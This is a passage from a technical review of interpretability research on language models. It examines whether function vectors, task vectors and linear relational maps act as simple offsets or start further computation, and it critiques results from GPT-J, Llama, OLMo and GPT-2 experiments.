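In this example, big and small swap sides between the query space and the answer space. The layers in between would have to produce that swap, and a sign flip is enough. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) gives some reason to expect this arrangement of opposites, because it derives that, for static word vectors within a category such as emotions, an antonym's vector is proportional to minus the original word's vector. Multiplying by a matrix can flip a sign, unlike adding an offset. The cycle argument therefore rules out an offset within a single space but does not determine whether anything nonlinear happens.

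The next-item and previous-item vectors allow a stronger argument that does not need a shared space. Suppose the next-item vector only adds a fixed bonus, and that it works for all seven days. For each day $i$, the following day must then score higher than the preceding one:

$$S(i{+}1 \mid i) + b(i{+}1) > S(i{-}1 \mid i) + b(i{-}1)$$

If we add up these inequalities over the week, the bonus of every day appears once on each side and cancels:

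$$\sum_i S(i{+}1 \mid i) > \sum_i S(i{-}1 \mid i)$$

So even without a vector, the model's scores for following days must add up to more than its scores for preceding days. If the previous-item vector also works for every day of the week by adding a fixed bonus to each word, the same steps show that the preceding days must have the higher total. Both cannot be true, so at least one vector must do more than add a fixed bonus to each word.

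This conclusion depends on both vectors working for every day of the week. Todd and colleagues' printed examples cover only Sunday and Monday, in both directions, and their accuracy curves are for the mixed word lists. Testing both vectors on all seven days would take fourteen short prompts.

None of this conflicts with the results of Merullo and colleagues, whose six additional relations included one task with opposites. That task only went from words such as "able" to opposites such as "unable", never the reverse, so an offset that adds "un-" would not also have to turn "unable" back into "able". GPT-2 Medium got 12% right on this task.

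### Rebuilding a vector from the words it promotes

Early decoding of a function vector often gives words that would be suitable answers. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the plural vector to words such as "cards" and "stocks". Perhaps the vector does nothing more than promote such a list. (The French vector decodes to fragments and the antonym vector to words like "negate", so the idea already looks doubtful for those tasks.)

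To test it, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that promote the same words. They decoded the function vector into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens. They then used gradient descent to find a vector that decodes to the same probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens only or for the whole vocabulary. These were the accuracies on prompts without examples:

| Task | Function vector (%) | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens (%) | Rebuilt from all tokens (%) |
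|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capital letters | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital cities | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains information beyond the words it promotes. The top-100 results support this for most tasks, but the support is much weaker for capital cities, where a list of cities recovered more than half of the accuracy. Oddly, matching the whole vocabulary gave lower accuracy on capitals than matching the top 100 words. Both figures for capitals varied a lot between runs (by 18.5 and 15.1 points), so this difference may be partly due to chance.

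In the whole-vocabulary results, the rebuilt vectors must do worse than the original function vectors because the match is imperfect or the length is wrong, not because the originals hold something that no word score can express. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, and 50,000 scores are normally more than enough to determine them. A vector that matched every score exactly would therefore be the original, except for properties such as its length that the final normalisation removes. The KL divergence is very small (0.0137 for antonyms), but it gives almost no weight to improbable words, and small errors on tens of thousands of them can add up to a different vector.

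A true offset would probably fail the top-100 test as well. Paris minus France lowers the scores of France and many related words, and a list of the highest-scoring words doesn't show those decreases. The experiment is good evidence that the vector doesn't work by just promoting a short list of words, but it provides little evidence about whether the vector is an offset.

### Does the bonus depend on the query?

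Another appendix to the same paper provides more direct evidence. Todd and colleagues measured how much the function vector for capitals raised the log-probability of individual words for South Africa and for Syria. They listed the five words that gained most for each country, along with the cities that the vector decodes to.

| Word | Gain for South Africa | Gain for Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Pretoria (first piece) | +4.7 | not in the top five (at most +3.8) |
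| Damascus | not in the top five (at most +3.7) | +4.9 |
| London | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Moscow | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Paris | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Bangkok | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Because probabilities must sum to 1, all the gains could shift up or down together from one country to the next even if the bonus were fixed, but the differences between the words' gains would stay the same. These differences are nearly constant for the four cities in the lower rows. London gains 1.0 more than Bangkok for South Africa and 0.9 more for Syria. The vector therefore seems to contain a general bonus for capitals.

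For South Africa, Pretoria gains 3.4 more than London. If the vector gave each word a fixed bonus, Pretoria would also gain 3.4 more than London for Syria. Its total gain would be 5.6, which would put it ahead of Damascus. But Pretoria is not among the top five for Syria, which are all Syrian place names or pieces of them. The other words that gain most for South Africa are the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. The later layers must be combining the vector with the country to find the right places.

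This is the best evidence in the paper that function vectors start further computation. It doesn't depend on cycles, and it concerns capitals, the relation for which an offset seemed most plausible. It would be more persuasive with more than two countries. Repeating the measurement for all capitals would show how much of the gain depends on the country.

### Adding the vector early or late

Todd and colleagues' remaining argument is that function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers of all the models they tested. Their effect dropped sharply to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the layers, most steeply in the largest models. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite pattern for FFN vectors in GPT-2 Medium, where replacing the output of any single feed-forward layer from layer 18 onwards improved the average reciprocal rank of the answer by about the same amount.

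A vector added to the residual stream at layer 9 or layer 25 remains in the sum until the end. If a function vector worked only by being present in the final sum, adding it at either layer would have the same effect. Adding it late fails, so adding it early must work through what the layers after it do with the vector.

That inference seems sound, but it doesn't show that the later layers do anything complicated. They might only turn the vector towards the output words, in the same way for every query, which would still produce a fixed bonus. Todd and colleagues take the depth pattern as a sign of nonlinear computation, but the pattern isn't enough to support that.

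A vector taken from middle-layer heads may also fail in late layers simply because it is too short to change the direction of the residual stream much. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly in length from layer to layer, faster than the outputs that the layers add. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that a similar problem may explain why its function vectors did not work at all in Gemma 3 on prompts without examples. Lengthening the vector for late layers would test this. If the longer vector worked there, function vectors would look more like offsets, although a vector of ordinary length would still need the later layers.

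Normalisation can also affect how well a vector works at a given layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B where a trained vector worked less well than in neighbouring layers. Adding a vector just after the next layer's normalisation step, instead of just before it, removed most of this drop in performance. So a drop at a particular layer need not mean that the vector was added after a computation it depends on.

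If task vectors start different computations, different tasks should also use different components in the later layers. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1-billion-parameter OLMo models given instructions to produce a comparative, an antonym or the colour of an animal. Nearly the same attention heads were active in the first two layers for all three tasks, but the patterns diverged in later layers. However, the tasks came from written instructions, not inserted vectors, and the active heads may not be the ones that produce the answer.

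### Can a vector work if its answer is never readable?

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated part of this work on 12 tasks with two versions each of three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but they are differences between the average hidden states with and without examples. They too worked best when added at early layers. In the base version of Llama, the vector for capitals reached 88% accuracy at layer 4 of 32. Without the vector, early decoding found the right capital among the top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Vectors with over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

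Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers. The incoherent words are consistent with this, but also with a vector that later layers have yet to turn towards the output.

The comparison between accuracy and readability is less convincing. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but as readable only if early decoding showed its first token at the first position. Even with the vector added, the right capital was readable in no more than 7.8% of cases in Llama. Early decoding at the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, so if the readings included that layer, most correct answers must have started after the first token or with a differently spelled token from the one checked. The gap between 88% accuracy and 5.6% readability may then reflect the scoring more than a hidden computation.

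The prompts also named the task, as in "What is the capital of...?", so the vector did not have to supply the relation. It may have helped mainly by making the model answer promptly.

Mistral behaved differently from Llama and Gemma. In instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for the colours of objects raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that task vectors write answers into the residual stream in Mistral and redirect later components in the other two families. That is possible, but the same scoring problem affects this comparison.

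### Training a vector and following it through the layers

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* avoids the question of which activations to extract. Its method starts with an arbitrary vector $\theta$, adds it to the hidden state at one layer of a prompt without examples, and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the right answer $y$ more likely:

$$\min_\theta\; -\log P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Training changes only $\theta$, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves the model's weights fixed. It runs for at most ten rounds of 100 examples and ends sooner if accuracy on separate validation examples stops improving. For the capitals task, 120 countries were available for training and 97 others were used for testing.

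Trained vectors at layer 16 of 32 averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks. At the same layer, function vectors reached 37.3% and the patched states of Hendel and colleagues reached 37.8%. Prompting with eight examples gave slightly under 80%. Using one fixed layer puts function vectors and patched states at a disadvantage, because their results depend heavily on the layer, but trained vectors were better at every other layer too.

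Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in the late layers, where extracted ones fail. The study takes this as evidence against a depth beyond which a model can no longer use a task vector. The result does not show that function vectors could work there, because the method trains a new vector for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors trained for late layers decode to words related to the task, while those trained for early layers decode to random words. A late vector can therefore work by directly raising the scores of suitable answers. This should be especially useful for classification, which made up four of the seven tasks, each with two to six possible labels.

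The study then asked how the vector's effect reaches the output. It tested whether one matrix $W$ could stand in for all the layers between the addition and the end:

$$x'_{\text{final}} - x_{\text{final}} \approx W\theta$$

Here $x_{\text{final}}$ is the final state without the vector and $x'_{\text{final}}$ is the final state with it. A single vector is not enough to fit a useful matrix, so the researchers made many variants of $\theta$ by adding random noise half as long as $\theta$. They recorded how each variant changed the final state and fitted $W$ to those changes.

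To check the matrix, they used it to construct a new task vector. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. With $E_w$ for the output vector of a word, they computed

$$\hat{\theta} \propto W^{\top}\left(E_{\text{positive}} + E_{\text{negative}}\right)$$

and scaled it to the length of $\theta$. If $W$ describes the later layers correctly, no other vector of this length raises the combined score of the two words more. At most layers, the constructed vector labelled reviews about as accurately as the trained one. So a transformer full of nonlinear steps can treat an added vector almost linearly.

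But film reviews are close to the easiest case for this account. The constructed vector promotes "positive" and "negative" together, so it cannot determine which label is right. The model must already have computed the sentiment, and the vector only makes it answer with one of the two words. A fixed bonus to both words is enough for that, but it could not select Pretoria for South Africa and Damascus for Syria, or make both the next-item and previous-item vectors work for every day of the week. The same fit on capitals or antonyms would be a much harder test of linearity.

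Another result from the study supports the same conclusion. A vector trained on a task with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" scored 46.2% on a different task with the labels "true" and "false", which is no better than guessing. But it scored between 0 and 1.3% on five tasks with other labels, so it had carried over little besides the labels.

### Rotation in early layers, scaling in late ones

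The matrix $W$ can be split into $W = Q\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ stretches a vector by different amounts along different directions and $Q$ rotates the result without changing its length. Applying $Q$ alone to vectors from early layers turned them towards the words "positive" and "negative", and they then decoded to task-related words. For vectors from late layers, $Q$ changed almost nothing, so their effect came mainly from stretching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change from delayed to immediate effects occurred between layers 18 and 20.

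Rotation offers a simple explanation for why function vectors fail when added at late layers. If the middle layers normally turn a vector towards the output words, one added after those layers will still point elsewhere. Rotation also accounts for the fragments that Nadaf's early vectors decoded to. But function vectors in GPT-J often decode to sensible answers without any rotation, so they would need a somewhat different explanation.

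Attention heads seem to cause most of the change in the vector's direction. At the position where the vector is inserted, each later head multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices, which is a linear operation as long as the attention weights stay the same. The study added up these products over all later heads, scaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and inserted it in place of the trained vector. This restored much of the accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and four other models, but not in the remaining three. A similar sum over the feed-forward layers restored far less. In all eight models, disabling the 10% of later heads that mattered most for the vector's effect lowered accuracy much more than disabling random heads.

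In Merullo and colleagues' account, feed-forward layers supply the relation vector, so the two studies emphasise different components. Merullo and colleagues also examine a different step, the update that turns Poland into Warsaw, whereas the other study follows a vector that a researcher has inserted into the model.

### Adding one task to another

Function vectors can also be added to each other. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and several simple tasks. First-Copy asks for the first item (Italy), Last-Copy for the last (France), and First-Capital for the capital of the first (Rome). From these they constructed a vector for a fourth task:

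$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

This applies the word2vec rule to tasks instead of words. Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should leave "give the capital instead of the item itself", and adding Last-Copy should supply "use the last item". If the arithmetic works, the model answers Paris.

The table gives each model's percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a function vector extracted from the combined task itself, and with the sum. Unlike most of Todd and colleagues' figures, these accuracies include queries that the model gets wrong even when the prompt contains examples.

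| Task applied to the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product to company | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |
| Capitalised word | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
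| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |

For capitals in GPT-J, the sum was almost twice as accurate as prompting with ten examples. In Llama 2 13B it was less than half as accurate, but in the 70B version it was again more accurate, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The sum did poorly on translation in every model, even the largest, which got 84% right with examples. In GPT-J and the 70B model, the sum did at least as well as the extracted vector in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The subtraction may remove features that the extracted vectors share but the task doesn't need.

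Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the list and transforming it are separate steps, each with its own signal. That would explain why the signals can be added even when the transformation is not an addition. The 47% result for antonyms in Llama 2 70B is an example, since the task vectors form a rough parallelogram even though no single offset turns words into their antonyms.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* found a similar result with trained vectors. Adding a vector for English to French and a vector for masculine to feminine made Llama-3.1-8B turn "actor" into "actrice" more often than examples of the combined task did. In both results, the parallelogram is between tasks rather than between query and answer words, so neither supports the claim that Poland plus a vector equals Warsaw.

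### Which vectors behave like offsets

The offset description fits the FFN vectors of GPT-2 Medium best. They work in late layers, they have similar effects across the last six layers, and for capital letters the sign matters, as expected of an offset. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the top third of the feed-forward layers with the uppercasing vector, accuracy on the coloured objects task was 29.5%, compared with 4.5% when they removed those layers. Subtracting the vector instead brought accuracy to 0%. The description fits less well for capital cities. Much of the improvement may come from a general boost to all capital cities, and the right city ranked first in only about a fifth of cases.

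Function vectors are better described as starting further computation than as word offsets. Their effect depends on the layers above them, and for the two countries with published figures, the cities they promote depend on the question. The patched states of Hendel and colleagues need later computation almost by construction, because later layers have to fetch the query word. In both cases, this computation could be as simple as looking up a country's capital after the vector has selected the relation.

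Vectors trained for late layers resemble a fixed bonus to the scores of certain output words, while those trained for early layers depend on later layers to turn them towards the answer. In the sentiment task, the later layers do this in nearly the same way for every review. It is unknown whether they also do it in nearly the same way for every country when the inputs are countries.

The two descriptions may apply to successive steps in the same model. A function vector could select "capital of" in the middle layers, and a later feed-forward layer could add a vector like Merullo and colleagues' $o_{\text{city}}$ in response. GPT-2 Medium would be a good model for testing this. A researcher could add a function vector for capitals at around layer 8 and compare the feed-forward output at layer 19 with $o_{\text{city}}$.

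## Testing hidden states for parallelograms and linear maps

Adding one fixed vector can turn Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing only if the vectors for the four words form something close to a parallelogram. Researchers can check this by recording hidden states for single words and comparing their positions. This shows what structure the states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

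### The word2vec test on hidden states

Feucht and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the word2vec test, on Llama-2-7b. A transformer's vector for a word depends on the text before it, so they put the same phrase in front of every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals. They then took the hidden state at the word's last token after a chosen layer. The phrase helps with ambiguous words such as "real", which is hard to recognise as a currency on its own. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to pay in". For common capitals, accuracy was slightly better with no phrase.

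A hidden state also carries information about spelling and capital letters, so Athens minus Greece contains many differences that have nothing to do with capitals. To filter these out, Feucht and colleagues used two groups of attention heads from their earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. The concept transformation is the sum of the products of the output and value matrices, $O$ and $V$, over the 80 strongest concept heads:

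$$L = \sum_{h \in C} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ keeps roughly the information these heads would pass on. The test is whether $Lx_{\text{Beijing}}$ is the nearest neighbour of $Lx_{\text{Athens}} - Lx_{\text{Greece}} + Lx_{\text{China}}$. A second matrix, made from the 80 strongest token heads, does the same for written form.

The concept transformation was 80% accurate, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting Llama-2-7b with five examples. The concept transformation also worked best for family words such as uncle and aunt, while the token transformation was better for spelling changes such as "code" to "coding". Both worked for plural nouns, presumably because a plural changes the meaning as well as adding an "s". Only the token transformation worked for verb forms such as "searches". For adverbs, comparatives and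 superlatives, neither group of heads did better than the sum of all heads in the model.

The arithmetic needs only a small part of each transformation. $L$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into 4,096 directions, ordered by how much $L$ stretches a vector along each. Keeping the 256 directions it stretches most and setting the rest to zero did not lower accuracy.

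Opposites failed, as expected, because the opposite of a word's opposite is the original word. Many relations in which several query words share an answer also failed, such as a word and its first letter. The errors on present participles are harder to explain. The nearest neighbour was often one of the three input words, which the original word2vec test excluded as answers. Allowing them makes this test stricter, but it is also easier because the candidates were only the words in the task, not the whole vocabulary.

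With so few candidates, a general direction from countries to capitals might be enough to find the right answer, since Beijing is probably already the capital most similar to China. Fournier and colleagues found that word2vec offsets for such relations contained mostly this general direction. Repeating the test with mismatched pairs, such as Athens minus Japan, would show how much of the 80% depends on matching each capital to its country.

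The experiment also leaves open whether the model does this arithmetic. The matrices in $L$ are the model's own, but they belong to heads in different layers, so no single step of the model computes $Lx$. The model also has no step that subtracts the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens.

### From an offset to an affine map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a broader class of maps. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the query word, in a middle layer. They predict the model's final hidden state, from which it reads off the answer, as

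$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every query word in a relation. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. An offset is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $s$ unchanged.

Other choices of $W$ can do things that an offset cannot, such as mapping two different words to the same point. Suppose Bolivia is at (6, 1) and Peru at (6, 2) in a toy plane. If $W$ sets the second coordinate to zero and $b$ is (0, 5), both countries map to (6, 5), which could be the vector for "Spanish". A $W$ that flips signs can swap opposites. If $W$ is zero, the output is $b$ for every query word.

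One could fit $W$ to example pairs, but Hernandez and colleagues derived it from the model. Let $F(s)$ be the final hidden state as a function of the query word's state, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The Jacobian of $F$ is the matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. They computed it for eight example words $s_i$ and averaged:

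$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \left[F(s_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i} s_i\right]$$

This is the straight-line approximation of $F$ near each example, averaged over the examples. Its slope was too small. Between the states of two countries, the model's output for capitals changed about four times as much as $W$ predicted. They therefore multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over relations, the map then predicted the same first token as the model 59% of the time, compared with 43% for $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the constant $b$, it still predicted the same token 17% of the time.

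They tested 47 relations, counting only query words that the model answered correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most of the query words. The table gives results for GPT-J, with ranges over different wordings of the prompt. The last column comes from an intervention described below.

| Relation | Map and model agree (%) | Edit changes the answer as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
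| Adjective to superlative | 92–93 | 96–97 |
| Country to capital | 84–87 | 92–94 |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81 | 90 |
| Person to occupation | 41–46 | 55–58 |

The wording of the question made little difference, so the map seems to belong to the relation itself. But some relations had no such map, even though GPT-J could answer questions about them. It correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible answers is too large for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

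### How much worse is addition alone?

Hernandez and colleagues also tested a pure offset, inspired by Merullo and colleagues. It predicts the final state as $s + b$, where $b$ is the average difference between the final state and $s$ over the examples. The offset did clearly worse than the full map for every type of relation, so they conclude that $W$ is necessary.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison in GPT-J and Llama-7b. The offset performed about as well as the affine map's constant $b$ alone, which suggests that adding $s$ contributed almost nothing. Offsets did best where dropping $b$ hurt the affine map most, which the study connects with semantic and encyclopedic relations. For many word forms, $W$ alone was enough to produce the full form.

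These results are evidence against a single offset that spans half the model, but they are much weaker evidence about the addition that Merullo and colleagues described. The tested offset has to map the state at the query word's position in a middle layer to the final state at the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" is already the top word at the last position when the feed-forward layer adds its vector, so the addition covers only one late step. The many earlier layers could still transform the query word in ways that need a matrix.

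Vector length may also be part of the problem. If the final state is much longer than the middle-layer state, then $b$ is also much longer than $s$, and $s$ has little effect on their sum. Multiplying $s$ by a fitted constant before adding $b$ would be a fairer test. This would add only one fitted number to the offset, whereas the matrix $W$ in GPT-J has about 16.8 million.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found with their two-step tasks that offsets across the whole depth of a model can still fit some tasks, but a good fit does not show that the model adds the offset.

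### Whether the model uses the map

To test for use, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose the model is about to answer "Warsaw" for Poland, and a researcher wants "Beijing". If $o$ and $o'$ are the final states for the two answers, the change to make in the state for Poland is

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of $W$. (A full inverse would amplify noise from the weak ones.) They added $\Delta s$ to the state for Poland, let the remaining layers run, and checked whether "Beijing" ranked first.

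On average, these edits succeeded 81% of the time in GPT-J. For the relations shown layer by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing one state with another, such as the state for Poland with the state for China. Copying the final state for the new answer into the query word's position gave different results, so the edits do not simply write the answer into the text. Edits succeeded more often for relations with more accurate maps (correlation 0.84).

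This shows that the model's answer depends on the directions in the query word's state that affect $Ws$. Some effect was expected because $W$ consists of the model's derivatives, which describe how small changes in $s$ affect the output. It is more informative that large changes lead to the intended answer. Several layers of attention and feed-forward steps together produce something close to $Ws + b$, so the result does not mean that the model multiplies $s$ by $W$ in any single step. The edit also does not show how much each layer contributes.

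In another experiment in the same paper, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. But applying the affine map to the hidden state at the last mention of the query word ("England" in this example) ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The hidden state can therefore contain the linear structure for a fact while the model bases its answer on something else, here probably the repeated text.

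### What the matrix and the constant each contribute

If each relation has its own map, the map for one relation should fail on others. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the query words of every other relation, mainly in GPT-J. Many maps were interchangeable. Three of the relations link occupations, university degrees and character traits to a gender, and their maps worked on one another's query words with around 65% accuracy. The map fitted to occupations did better on character traits than the one fitted to character traits. Relations whose answer is a country formed a similar group.

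Some of the overlap was accidental. The map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective. But overall, Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "the country connected with this", rather than a specific relation.

This helps explain why they could compress the maps so heavily. The 47 separate matrices have about 788 million entries, but a shared model with fewer than one million parameters was more accurate than the maps from the Jacobian method, which averaged 41%. However, the compressed maps were trained on the correct answers, and memorisation accounts for some of that lead. On new query words from a larger set of 79 relations, they averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The shared model could produce a map for an unseen relation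 only if it had trained on a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6", the model reached 96% on relations it had not seen.

A map that extracts only "the city connected with this country" could not distinguish a capital from a largest city. In many countries these are the same, so *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) used 22 countries where they differ and for which OLMo-3-7B gives both correctly. It combined the constant $b$ from one relation with the matrix $W$ from the other, and did the same with the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied $b$.

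| Relation that supplies $b$ | Its own $W$ | $W$ from the paired relation | $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (of 22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (of 22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position (of 24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (of 24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities, the constant for capitals still produced twelve capitals. The matrix seems to supply the model's information about the country, and the constant determines which fact the map produces. This is the best evidence in this line of work for an additive relation vector. The part specific to the relation is a fixed vector that the map adds, although the sum differs from word2vec's "Poland plus capital-of" because $W$ first transforms the vector for Poland.

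The experiment is limited to two pairs of relations, and even the unmodified map for capitals got only 12 of 22 countries right, while the model got all 22. It also tests an approximation of the model without intervening in the model itself. A natural next step would be to insert the difference between the two constants into a real run. If the model then named the capital when asked for the largest city, the constant would be a task vector in the full sense.

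### Pretraining frequency

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* partly explains why a map exists for capitals but not for chief executives. The edits with the inverted map succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when a relation's query and answer words occurred together often enough in the training text. The threshold, averaged over a relation's pairs, was about 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer joint occurrences, but three models are too few to establish that.

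The study also tested OLMo checkpoints saved after 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold early already had good maps, so a good map does not depend on the model first becoming more capable in general. Across relations, successful edits correlated more strongly with joint occurrences of the query and answer words (0.82) than with occurrences of the query word (0.66) or the answer word (0.59), which suggests that the two words have to appear together in the training data.

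Star names and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits worked in only 44% of cases. The model must recall many of these facts in a way that one affine map does not capture. By contrast, at one point in training, edits for foods and their countries of origin succeeded 65% of the time while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Later training closed this gap. For this relation, usable linear structure apparently developed before reliable answers.

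All of this evidence is correlational. Relations with frequent pairs, such as countries and their largest cities, differ from relations with rare pairs in many other ways, including how many answers are possible. Training two copies of a small model on the same facts, but repeating one set of pairs more often in one copy's training data, would test the effect of frequency directly.

### Predicting which relations have a map

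Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends mainly on the query word. On this view, capitals are easy because the state for Poland already promotes "Warsaw" before anyone asks about a capital. To measure this, they built a map that uses no information about the relation. They averaged Jacobians over other entities of the same type, in the neutral prompt "France is known for", and applied the resulting map to the state for Poland. They then decoded the output and recorded how high the model's answer ranked.

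In OLMo-3-7B, the affine map for capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the one for people's fathers agreed 7.5% of the time. Across 28 relations, the neutral measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with this agreement. In the same model, the correlation was 0.46 for joint occurrences in the training text and 0.57 for occurrences of the answer word. Frequency was therefore a weaker predictor here than in the earlier study, although that study measured linearity by successful edits.

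The neutral measure performed less well in some of the other six models. In GPT-J its correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.47 for plain early decoding of the query word's state. Early decoding was also better in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The measure also failed in a predictable way at the extremes. It overestimated how well maps would work for parents and chief executives, relations that each have hundreds of possible answers, and underestimated how well they would work for relations with few. For example, a name does not particularly bring its gender to mind, but a map can still do well when there are only two possible answers.

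Like Hernandez and colleagues' study, this one checks only the first token of the answer, which can inflate the scores. In one relation that scored unexpectedly well, where a person studied, OLMo-3-7B's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produces "University" would agree with it 59% of the time. Some query words are also ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which seem to relate to the rabbi Henry Sobel. An affine map may look poor in such cases because the model's hidden state represents the wrong person.

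### Training a probe instead of deriving the map

The Jacobian method can also miss linear structure. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on hidden states for whole sentences. For a question such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?", they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "past", "present" and "future". The probe then had to reproduce these probabilities from the state for the sentence alone, without the question:

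$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'} \cdot s + b_{y'})}$$

Each possible answer $y$ has its own weights $w_y$ and constant $b_y$, and training minimised the KL divergence from the model's probabilities.

In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probes matched the models' answers with F1 scores above 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement) on tense and on whether a statement is true. For the language of a sentence, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Maps from the Jacobian method scored close to the probes only on truth. The two methods needed different prompts, which made the models behave differently, so some of the difference in scores may not be due to the maps.

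Llama was poor at distinguishing opinions from facts, with an F1 score of 0.63 against the correct labels, but the probe scored 0.88 against Llama's own answers. A hidden state can therefore predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Rephrasing the question about truth, for example with "valid" and "invalid" as the possible answers, hardly affected the probe in Llama but changed the results a lot in Gemma, especially in early layers.

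These tasks have between two and twenty possible answers, so they are much easier for a linear map than choosing among all cities. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes on names, described earlier, had a harder task: ranking the answer above every other token in the vocabulary. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. The score for people was already 0.44 in the input vectors, before the first layer. A surname alone can suggest a nationality or a native language, so part of what a probe finds may be a good guess rather than a recalled fact.

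Training makes a probe more sensitive, but it also makes the probe's results weaker evidence about what the model uses. The Jacobian map consists of derivatives of the computation that produces the answer, while a trained probe can pick up any pattern that correlates with the answer, including patterns the model ignores. Neither study edited the pretrained models' hidden states along the directions its probes found.

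### Parallelograms in human and model analogies

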